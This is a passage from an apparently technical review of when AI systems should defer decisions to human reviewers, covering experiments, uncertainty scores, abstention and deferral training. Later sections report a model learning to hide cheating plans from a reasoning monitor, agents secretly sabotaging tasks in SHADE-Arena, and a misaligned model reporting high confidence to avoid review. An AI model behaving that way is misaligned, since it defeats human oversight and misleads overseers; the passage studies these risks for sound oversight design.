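The prediction did harm because the model's errors overlapped with people's. On images the model got right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could improve few answers. On images it got wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway. Their accuracy on those images was 41.9% when they saw only the prediction, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. People were also more likely to adopt the model's answer when they were less confident in their own.

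It is less clear why the deferral notice helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder on images they believed were difficult, but they did not record how long people took. Participants saw the notice on only half of the images. In a real review queue, every case would carry it, and people might soon stop paying attention to it. Two experts who work with the Serengeti images took the same survey and also did better with the notice, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

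Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar notice on 259 clinicians. The clinicians' task was to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment. The AI scored each condition separately and could withhold one score while showing the others.

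Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's scores. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had chosen to withhold. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that the notice did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The results below cover the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong or nearly always wrong.

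| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy could overlook the increase. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may be worse than an unneeded one.

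They suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI score to mean that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed the opposite. Conditions with a score still visible may also have come to mind more easily. The order of the survey may have contributed too, since the patients without AI always came first. But unneeded treatments did not fall in the same way, so a general reluctance to treat later patients doesn't fit the results well.

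Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used an AI decision tool and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The difference is at least a reason to repeat the measurement once staff are used to a system.

The study cannot show how much a hospital would gain from deferral. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, and the AI was right on only about 10% of them, a rate almost any clinician would beat. A real trigger would also withhold many correct scores, and the clinicians' accuracy on those cases matters just as much. The study does test the assumption, made in most simulations of deferral, that a person who receives a case decides as if there were no AI. A simulation based on the clinicians' unaided decisions would have predicted that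 they would miss 31% of needed treatments.

### Two routing experiments with different results

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, routing alone raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, as the gain formula predicts. People got about 30 more sentences right than the AI would have, out of 1,918. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on the exact threshold.

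That gain depends on majority votes averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence. In the study's next round, individual raters without help averaged 67.3% on the same 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the earlier majority vote. With one rater per deferred sentence, the lead over the AI would be 6.8 points and the gain about 1.0 point. A team that plans to send each case to one reviewer should measure how well reviewers judge alone.

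Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a much wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, puzzles, long reading passages, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the team used its most common answer. Over 420 people recruited online also answered the questions, with three to five people per question.

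The team set aside one source that the AI had almost solved. On the test questions from the other eight, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%.

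To study the hard cases, Xu and colleagues took the questions on which the AI was least confident, usually the lowest tenth from each source. On the 122 of these in the test set, individual people scored 28.4%, the human majority 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. The sample is small, and the team's statistical model showed no significant difference between the AI and unaided humans.

Like the camera-trap study, both studies split the human results by whether the AI was right, so error overlap can be compared across all three. The camera-trap column uses the natural mix of deferred images, and the other two columns use individual raters without AI help.

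| | Camera traps | Fact-checking | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on the deferred or low-confidence cases | 57.7% | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's accuracy where the model is right | 66.3% | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| People's accuracy where the model is wrong | 50.5% | 61.5% | 19.3% |
| Model errors corrected, per 100 cases | 21 | 24 | 12 |
| New errors made, per 100 cases | 19 | 17 | 21 |
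| Ceiling for perfect routing | 79% | 85% | 50% |
| Model accuracy below which deferral helps | 60% | 68% | 25% |

Of the last five rows, all but the people's accuracy are calculated from the published figures. In all three studies, people do worse where the model is wrong. The gap is 10 points in the fact-checking study, 16 in the camera-trap study and 24 for the mixed questions, and the benefit of deferral shrinks as the gap grows. This pattern is what one would expect from the formula, but three studies with different tasks can't establish that it holds generally.

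Even in the successful case, the fact-checking system, a single rater introduces 17 new errors while correcting 24 of the AI's for every 100 sentences deferred. In the camera-trap case, a coin toss would also produce the 79% ceiling, so that figure is not evidence that a better trigger would improve results much.

People's accuracy on cases the model gets wrong may depend on their motivation. Jain and colleagues offered one group of unaided raters a bonus for accuracy. On the sentences the AI got wrong, this group scored 67.1%, compared with 61.4% for those without a bonus. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the increase over all 280 sentences was not significant. Even so, a test with well-motivated participants may overstate how accurate a bored reviewer will be.

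### Why the two experiments disagree

The raters are unlikely to be the main reason, because both studies recruited lay people through the online platform Prolific and neither required knowledge of the subject.

The difference between the tasks explains more. Fact-checking requires deciding whether one sentence is accurate, which a lay person with a search engine can often do, and the human majority was only seven points behind the AI over the whole set. The mixed questions include many that a lay person is unlikely to be able to answer, and there the human majority was 19 points behind. On the low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written to be extremely hard, the human majority and the AI both scored zero, so deferring those questions cannot help.

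The two studies had similar results on their most similar tasks. In the study by Xu and colleagues, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on the factual questions that need a web search. This gain of 1.6 points is the same as in the earlier fact-checking study, but it amounts to only three questions out of 180. On the 20 low-confidence questions of this kind, the human majority was right 45% of the time and the AI 30%.

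The opposite happened on transcripts from SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an office task and may be secretly sabotaging it. On the six low-confidence transcripts, the AI was right on five and the human majority was right on one. Six transcripts are too few to prove much, but they show how an average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. A designer with several kinds of case needs to measure each kind separately.

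The studies also chose their hard cases differently. Jain and colleagues looked for a threshold below which people did better than the AI, and reported results on the same sentences they had used to find it. Xu and colleagues used a stricter test, choosing their routing thresholds on 40% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Their low-confidence set was a fixed share of each source, whether or not people were likely to do better on it. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so no confidence threshold could have separated out the cases worth deferring.

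Human answers in the later study may also have been less independent of AI than they appear. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. If some asked a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, the error overlap would have increased. Real reviewers may also consult chatbots, so the overlap could be realistic, but a test should record it.

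Some of the ground-truth labels are also questionable. Xu and colleagues asked people whether the AI agent in a SHADE-Arena transcript was behaving suspiciously, but they labelled a transcript deceptive only if the sabotage succeeded. A person who noticed a failed attempt would therefore be marked wrong. People scored 42% on these transcripts, while someone who called every one suspicious would have scored about 67%, the share labelled deceptive. The labels may partly explain the low score.

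The team also notes that it tested one AI model and no domain experts, and that the questions came from public datasets the model may have seen in training. If the true gain is 0.4 points, the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting it, so the result is compatible with no gain or a somewhat larger one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the cases where people are right, rather than human accuracy. The gap between 69.3% and a ceiling of about 78% partly supports this, but some of the 8.9% must be lucky guesses. On the low-confidence questions, the ceiling for individual people is only about 50%, so better routing between the same two sets of answers would still leave about half the answers wrong. For these questions, human accuracy looks like at least as large an obstacle.

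### Experts and the mix of cases

The results might differ with experts, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge for their science questions. The best available comparison is with the clinicians, who without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time in cases where the AI was nearly always wrong. That is close to the 61.5% that lay fact-checkers achieved on the AI's errors, and far above the 19.3% on the mixed questions. The clinicians' accuracy fell to 55% when they were told that the AI was deferring. The main results exclude the cases the AI got right, so they cannot show how far the clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's, or whether a realistic deferral trigger would produce a gain.

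Radiology has many expert readers and often a later diagnosis to check their judgments against, but its published figures frequently don't measure how well those readers judge the deferred cases. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, the radiologists' average AUC, a measure of how well their ratings separate cancers from healthy cases, was 83.0 without help and 84.3 with AI help in uncertain cases. The confidence intervals overlap widely. Both figures cover all the mammograms, so they do not show whether the radiologists did better than the AI on the uncertain ones.

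*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022) examines something closer to a deferral scheme, using 122,969 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, each read independently by two radiologists. An AI system gave each examination a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the AI had cleared the examinations scoring 1 to 5 and left the rest to the radiologists, their reading volume would have halved. The share of women with a cancer found at screening would have fallen from 0.61% to 0.60%, and recalls for further tests from 3.2% to 2.6%.

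These estimates reuse judgements that radiologists made while reading every examination. Under the new scheme, cancers would be about twice as common among the examinations they read. The simulation assumes that they would read each image as they did before.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. If the test images had a similar mix, the rarer class would make up 12% to 16% of the cases deferred to the human, four or five times its normal share.

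To test whether such a shift affects people, the team asked 226 participants to sort 150 galaxy images that a deferral method had selected into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants saw a balanced set, and others saw one in which one class heavily outnumbered the other. Those with the unbalanced set were less accurate on the more common class, whichever class that was.

Research on visual search would predict a different effect, since people tend to miss rare targets in airport security and breast screening. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants had expected a more even split and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row, as students do when a multiple-choice test has too many Cs. That explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and sorting galaxies is very different from clinical work. Radiologists also know that most mammograms are healthy,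 so they may not expect an even split.

If the mix does affect people's judgement, a balanced test sample is risky. The adjustment for the camera-trap study assumes that people would be equally accurate on the natural and artificial mixes, and so does the break-even formula when a designer uses it to compare triggers. Moving the threshold changes which cases reach the queue and in what proportions, so anyone who moves it far should measure the reviewers' accuracy again.

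## Choosing the signal that triggers a deferral

Every deferral scheme needs a score that separates the cases a model is likely to get wrong from the rest. Designers can take the score from the model's output probabilities, compare several models or several answers from one model, or prompt the model to rate its own confidence. These options differ in how much computation they need and which kinds of error they detect, but none detects an error that the model makes consistently and with full confidence.

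### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how well a score ranks cases. It plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share accepted, as test cases with known answers are accepted one by one from the most to the least confident. Suppose a model gets eight of ten cases right, and its two errors rank fourth and tenth. The error rate is zero for the first three cases, 20% for the first five, 11% for the first nine and 20% for all ten. Deferring the last case removes one error, but removing both requires deferring the last seven.

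A perfect score would rank both errors last. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, the lowest possible selective risk at coverage $\phi$ is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{a}{\phi}\right),$$

so the perfect curve for this model stays at zero up to 80% coverage. Rabanser traces the gap between real and perfect curves to five sources: unavoidable noise in the data, limits of the model, poor ranking, small samples, and other problems such as a change in the kind of input.

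Researchers often summarize a score's performance with a single number, such as the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, or AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. In the ten-case example, the right answer ranks higher in 11 of the 16 possible pairs of right and wrong answers, so AUROC is 0.69. Both measures average over coverage levels that a team may never use. A clinic whose doctors can review a tenth of its scans should compare scores by their error rate at 90% coverage.

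Many models output probabilities that are too high, and a designer can correct them against observed accuracy. Rabanser shows that a correction that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. It can still improve deferral, because the optimal rule compares the model's chance of being right with the human's. Suppose a model's stated probability is 90% on a group of cases, but it is right on only 80% of them and a human would be right on 85%. The human should take these cases, but without the correction the system would keep them.

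### Output probabilities and ensembles

The simplest score is the probability a classifier gives to its top class, $\max_c f_c(x)$. It requires only the classifier's normal output, and it tends to be low for inputs that lie between two known classes. It is less useful for unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained on, so a meaningless image can still receive a confident label.

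An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average. Bayesian methods also average the predictions of many networks. They start from a probability distribution over a network's weights, update it with the training data, and draw the networks from the updated distribution. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so people use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout.

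Both approaches can separate noise in the data from the model's lack of knowledge. Let $H$ be entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and let $p_m$ be the probabilities from network $m$ of $M$. Then

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + D.$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each network, and $D$ measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks both give a scan a 50% chance of showing disease, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and $D$ is zero. If one network gives a second scan a 99% chance and the other gives it 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but $D$ accounts for 0.92 of it. The top class probability of the average prediction is 50% for both scans, so it doesn't distinguish them.

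The two scans call for different responses. The first may be blurred, and a doctor looking at the same image will probably do no better than the model, so a new scan would help more than a second opinion. The second may be of a kind that was rare in the training data, and a doctor who has seen many like it could well do better than the model. Disagreement is therefore the more promising trigger for a hand-over. However, this distinction depends on the model's inputs, because a case that looks like pure noise from those inputs alone can be easy for a doctor who has the patient's history.

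Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Rabanser developed a method that needs only one training run, comparing copies of a single network saved at different points in its training. If the predicted answer for a case keeps changing late in training, the final answer is more likely to be wrong. These methods all miss errors that come from the training data, because networks trained on the same mislabelled images tend to give the same wrong answer.

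### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model can produce different answers to the same question, so a designer can ask it several times and count how many answers agree. The fact-checking system used this measure of agreement, rating each sentence 50 times.

Counting is harder when answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, semantic entropy is

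$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

If 20 answers split 12, 5 and 3 among three meanings, their semantic entropy is 1.35 bits. It is zero if all 20 mean the same thing and 4.3 bits if each has a different meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They excluded errors that a model repeats every time, such as a common misconception learned in training. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has zero semantic entropy.

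Later results with a newer model favour asking the model how confident it is. Xu and colleagues compared 19 scores, computed from 20 answers per question by GPT-5-mini, on 191 questions from eight sources. Agreement among the answers and their entropy had AUROCs between about 0.69 and 0.73, while the model's average stated confidence reached 0.76. The confidence attached to the majority answer did best, at 0.80, or 0.81 after recalibration. The 191 questions appear to be the researchers' low-confidence set, in which the AI's accuracy ranged from zero on one source to over 80% on others. Part of the 0.81 may therefore come from telling hard sources from easy ones, which would not help when all the cases are of one kind.

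### Asking the model to check

Stated confidence is easy to obtain, since the model only has to add a number to its answer, but the number usually needs correcting. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, and Xu and colleagues reduced this gap to between 5 and 8 points by recalibrating on separate questions.

In self-verification, the model sees its own answer in a second prompt and judges whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the next word. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small open models with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The baseline was the probability each model gave to its chosen option, adjusted for the option's length. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from the baseline's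 0.56 to 0.89.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.59 to 0.67, and three of the other four got worse with the standard checking prompt. TinyLlama fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so it tended to give its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. A misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer may well affect its check of that answer too. On these questions, the option's probability without length adjustment was often the better score, and it needs no second prompt. The models are far weaker than current ones, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two kinds of question.

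Models can also check the question before anyone relies on the answer. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on tax cases with contradictory facts, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The prompt told the models to return "null" if the facts did not determine the tax. The four models that were most accurate on normal cases returned "null" for at most 15% of the contradictory ones, and 63% to 76% of the time they returned the answer to the original case.

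When a separate prompt asked the same four models only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak made the system abstain whenever this check reported a contradiction. Across all six models, abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 70% and 83%, and accuracy on normal cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. That is a large benefit for one extra call. These are also good cases to defer, because even an adviser who is worse than the model at tax calculations can phone the client and ask about the contradiction.

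### Estimating the human's chance of being right

All of these scores estimate whether the model is wrong, but a trigger also needs an estimate of whether the human is right, because the optimal rule compares the two.

Xu and colleagues tried several rules that combined people's stated confidence with the AI's. One deferred a question only if the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the human's was above another. The best of these rules was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a threshold on the AI's confidence alone. People's confidence predicted their errors less well than the AI's confidence predicted its own. After recalibration, predicting the AI's errors from its confidence gave a mean squared error 19% lower than assuming its average accuracy on every question. For the human majority, the reduction was 11%.

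People can state their confidence only after working on a case, so a rule that needs their confidence for every case saves them no time. To save time, the system has to predict human accuracy from features of the case.

The disagreements in this study suggest what those features might be. Among the factual questions that need a web search, the human majority got 12 right that the AI got wrong, and each could be answered with one direct search. The AI did better on questions that required linking several facts. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, people noticed attempts to talk a user into revealing an email address, and the AI flagged suspicious links. A rule based on the type of case might work better than one based on confidence. But the team found these patterns by reading a small number of disagreements, and nobody has tested whether the patterns predict new ones.

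### Confident errors

A deferral scheme cannot correct an error in a case it accepts. At coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, system error is at least $\phi R$, however good the human is. In the fact-checking study, the model made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences it rated with high confidence. Perfect reviewers would have fixed the other 111, but system error would still have been 6.5%.

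Raising the threshold would catch some of these errors, but the system would also defer many more correct answers. When confidence is unrelated to accuracy, changing the threshold does not help. Xu and colleagues found roughly this on their three deception datasets, where GPT-5-mini had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

| Score | AUROC on the 191 mixed questions | AUROC on 306 deception transcripts |
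|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the majority answer | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.69–0.73 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.69–0.73 | 0.52 |

The other scores did no better, and recalibration cannot help because the scores do not separate the model's errors from its correct answers. The main cause was SHADE-Arena, where the model was wrong on about 40% of transcripts but still highly confident.

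Of the four scores in the table, only confidence in the majority answer has solid evidence. It was available for all 306 transcripts, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.08. The other three scores require repeated answers, which only 30 transcripts had, so their margin is at least ±0.2. The questionable SHADE-Arena labels could also distort the results, because a model that confidently flagged a failed sabotage attempt would be counted as confidently wrong. A fair conclusion is that nobody has shown that confidence works for detecting deception, and a designer should not assume that it does.

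Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes how confident errors can arise in a model that Anthropic studied. A circuit in the model made it decline to answer by default, and another signal switched this circuit off when the model recognised a name. If the model recognised the name but lacked the fact in question, the signal could still switch the circuit off, and the model then made up an answer. These errors concern familiar subjects, where readers are also less likely to be suspicious.

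The two remaining remedies are to sometimes send a person cases that the system would normally accept, as an audit, and to look for evidence beyond the model's final answer. For the second, Xu and colleagues suggest training detectors on the model's internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, because it found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable even when they go on to answer an unsolvable one.

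### Abstention in newer models

Designers would have less need for a separate score if models reliably declined to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much medicine to give the dog.

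Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them worse at it. Abstention fell by an average of 24% in two reasoning models compared with the versions they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training targets. In both models, longer reasoning generally improved accuracy, while abstention stayed the same or declined.

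The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. Such expressions could be used to trigger a deferral, but this also flagged more questions that the model could answer. The problem was worst in s1, which was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length. A system prompt describing when to abstain was a simpler improvement and caused few extra refusals.

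The 24% figure comes from two old models, but later work supports the direction of the result. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions, and the reasoning models again had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. But not all reasoning models have this weakness. The four accurate models in the tax study were all reasoning models, and they almost never returned the original answer when a required figure was missing. They were explicitly allowed to return "null", which probably helped.

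Results for the newest models vary widely. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, with an option to abstain. Each question came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. The table shows approximate results for four of the models, with the shares of right and wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

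| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained with the right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues emphasise the last column because removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five points on average across the eight models. ChatGPT Astra rarely chose a wrong option when the right one was present, but it chose a wrong option on 26% of questions when the right one was removed.

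For deferral, the first three columns matter more. ChatGPT Astra answered 37% of the questions and got about 8% of those wrong, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered nearly all of them and got 42% wrong. If a team deferred only when the model abstained, switching between these two models would change the share of cases sent to reviewers from almost none to almost two-thirds, or the reverse. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is present, but a model that does not know an obscure finding ought to abstain. Still, ChatGPT Astra probably withheld many right answers, given that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol got 58% right. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the labels may be wrong.

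AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting has the top accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46 out of 100. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to about 10%. When the model lacked the right answer, it was about twice as likely to give a wrong one as to hold back.

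Training can target abstention directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to reply with the exact words "I don't know", which software can detect without a second model to interpret them. Whether this works depends on what the training rewards.

### Rewards for guessing and for hiding doubt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because common tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right still scores higher on average by answering. Naru News reports that nine of the ten widely used tests in the paper's survey give no credit for "I don't know".

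Their proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%. This is Chow's rule expressed as a marking scheme. The penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is far too low for a medical diagnosis, so a model can score well on it without abstaining often enough for a hospital.

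The remedy assumes that the grader recognises wrong answers. Suppose the grader notices only a share $v$ of them and marks the rest as right. The expected score for answering is then $p + (1-p)(1-v-v\lambda)$, and answering pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v(1+\lambda)}.$$

With a penalty of 3, a grader who notices every error produces the intended threshold of 75%. If the grader notices half of the errors, the threshold falls to 50%. If the grader notices a quarter or fewer, the model should always answer. Raising the penalty to 7 would restore the 75% threshold for a grader who notices half of the errors, but choosing that penalty requires knowing $v$, which can't be measured without ground truth.

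The effect is likely to be strongest on the cases that most need deferral. Graders miss more errors when a case is hard to check, so training on those cases gives the model the weakest incentive to abstain. A designer who measures abstention only on questions with clear answers would miss this effect.

It also matters whether training makes models optimize for the grader's verdict rather than for what users need. If a grader rates confident answers higher but users need to hear about doubts, a model that optimizes for the verdict will probably leave the doubts out.

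A system can defer when the model's written reasoning shows signs of doubt, but this signal may become unreliable if training also acts on the reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested the effect of such training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training on coding tasks, they penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this pressure, the model learned to leave its plans to cheat out of its reasoning and still cheated often. Expressions of doubt could disappear in the same way if a developer penalised them, for instance to reduce unnecessary deferrals. The number of deferrals would then fall, which would look like an improvement.

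### Reliability and misalignment

An uncertainty score estimates how likely an answer is to match the training target, which may differ from what people want. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent to close as many support tickets as possible. The agent may be 99% sure, and correct, that marking a ticket as resolved will close it, even though the customer's problem remains. A confidence threshold would therefore not trigger a deferral.

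A model that conceals its aims is a harder case because it can choose what confidence to state. Rabanser describes dishonest operators who lower a model's confidence for chosen users, which shows that confidence can vary separately from accuracy. A model trying to avoid review would have an incentive to report high confidence. A separate monitor would avoid relying on the model's own report, but on the deception transcripts, such a monitor's confidence did not indicate when it was likely to be wrong.

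Uncertainty can arguably help with misalignment too. In the off-switch game, the robot consults the human because it is unsure what the human wants, even if it knows exactly what its action will do. A designer could apply the same idea by training several models to predict which outcomes people prefer and deferring when their predictions conflict. For the ticket agent, one model might have learned to predict that people value closed tickets and another that they value solved problems. Their predictions would conflict over closing a ticket without solving the problem, so the agent would ask a human.

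This could catch many honest misunderstandings, but only if at least one of the candidate models has learned something close to the right preference. If all of them learned from managers who saw only the number of closed tickets, they would agree, and the agent would be confidently wrong about values, just as an ensemble can be confidently wrong about an image. The agent must also treat the human's answer as evidence about what it should do. An agent with a settled aim of its own would have no reason to ask, except perhaps to appear cooperative.

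Uncertainty scores are therefore mainly a tool for reliability. They can also help with misalignment when a system is unsure what people want and its training has given it a reason to find out. If a system is sure of the wrong aim, the trigger has to be something other than its confidence, such as a rule that sends every payment above a fixed amount to a person. Such a rule also sends many harmless payments, and the person still has to recognise the bad ones.

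## Training a deferral rule when the labels may be wrong

A designer with records of past cases can train the deferral rule instead of choosing a threshold by hand. A trained rule can pick up patterns that a confidence score misses, such as a kind of scan that the doctor reads well and the model reads badly. But it also depends on the labels in those records, and if they are wrong where human judgement is weak, the rule can learn to send cases to the worse judge.

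### The standard algorithm

Most later work builds on the method of Mozannar and Sontag, which has four steps:

1. Collect triples $(x, y, m)$ of an input, its true label and the human's answer.
2. Give the network one output for each class and an extra output for "defer". Scale the outputs so that they are positive and add up to 1.
3. Train the network to reduce the average of the loss below.
4. On a new case, find the largest output. If it is the "defer" output, hand the case to the human, and otherwise answer with the class it stands for.

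Writing $p$ for the scaled outputs, the loss on one triple is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the true label a high probability. The second term applies only when the human was right, and it is small when the "defer" output is high. When the human was wrong, only the first term remains, so training raises the true label's output, which tends to lower the "defer" output because the outputs add up to 1.

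The designer wants to minimise system error, but the number of errors changes in jumps as the network's parameters change, and standard training methods need a function that changes smoothly. The loss above is a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Mozannar and Sontag prove that it is consistent, which means that the classifier and deferral rule with the lowest expected surrogate loss also have the lowest system error.

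The proof is short. For a given input, let $\eta_k$ be the probability that class $k$ is the right answer and $q$ the probability that the human is right. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k - q \log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

A sum of this form is lowest when each output is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The weights add up to $1+q$, so the best outputs are $p_k = \eta_k/(1+q)$ and $p_{\text{defer}} = q/(1+q)$. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the human has a 70% chance of being right. The best outputs are then 35%, 18% and 6% for the classes and 41% for "defer", so the system defers because "defer" has the largest output. This happens whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model's best guess, and deferring in those cases is the optimal rule.

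This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. A real network may have to fit some cases less well to fit others better, so Mozannar and Sontag also offer a version that gives less weight to classifying cases the human gets right. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that such specialisation makes the model useless as an adviser on the cases it defers, and that it performs badly on them if the reviewers are unavailable.

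The true label $y$ appears in both terms, because computing the second requires knowing whether the human was right. If the labels contain errors, the loss is still consistent, but with respect to those labels, so training finds the rule that best matches them rather than the truth. Errors do the most damage on cases the system might defer, where a small difference between $q$ and the largest $\eta_k$ determines whether the model or the human answers. These are often the cases that people find hardest to label.

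The method also needs a human answer for every training case. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) studied a two-stage approach that needs fewer human answers. The model is first trained on a large set of cases with true labels but no human answers, and the deferral rule is then trained on a smaller set with both. They prove that the maximum loss in performance, compared with training the model and rule together, shrinks as the model becomes more flexible relative to the rule. A large network may therefore not need human answers while it learns the task. Both stages still use true labels, which in practice may come from an objective measurement, such as a lab test, or only from a majority vote, as in hate-speech data.

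### Experts who make mistakes or change over time

Several recent methods allow for experts who are inaccurate or whose accuracy changes. They still rely on knowing when the expert is right.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) studies models that first predict features a person can recognise, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then use those features to predict a final answer, such as the species. The paper's version can defer any feature, or the final answer, to a human. Its training loss sums a deferral loss for each feature and the final answer, so training requires the true value of each.

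In a test on bird photographs with 112 features, simulated people made mistakes about the features but never about the species. A model that could defer on both the features and the species did no better than one that could defer only on the species. This is a reason not to ask fallible people for help with every intermediate step, but their mistakes could be counted only because the dataset included the true feature values.

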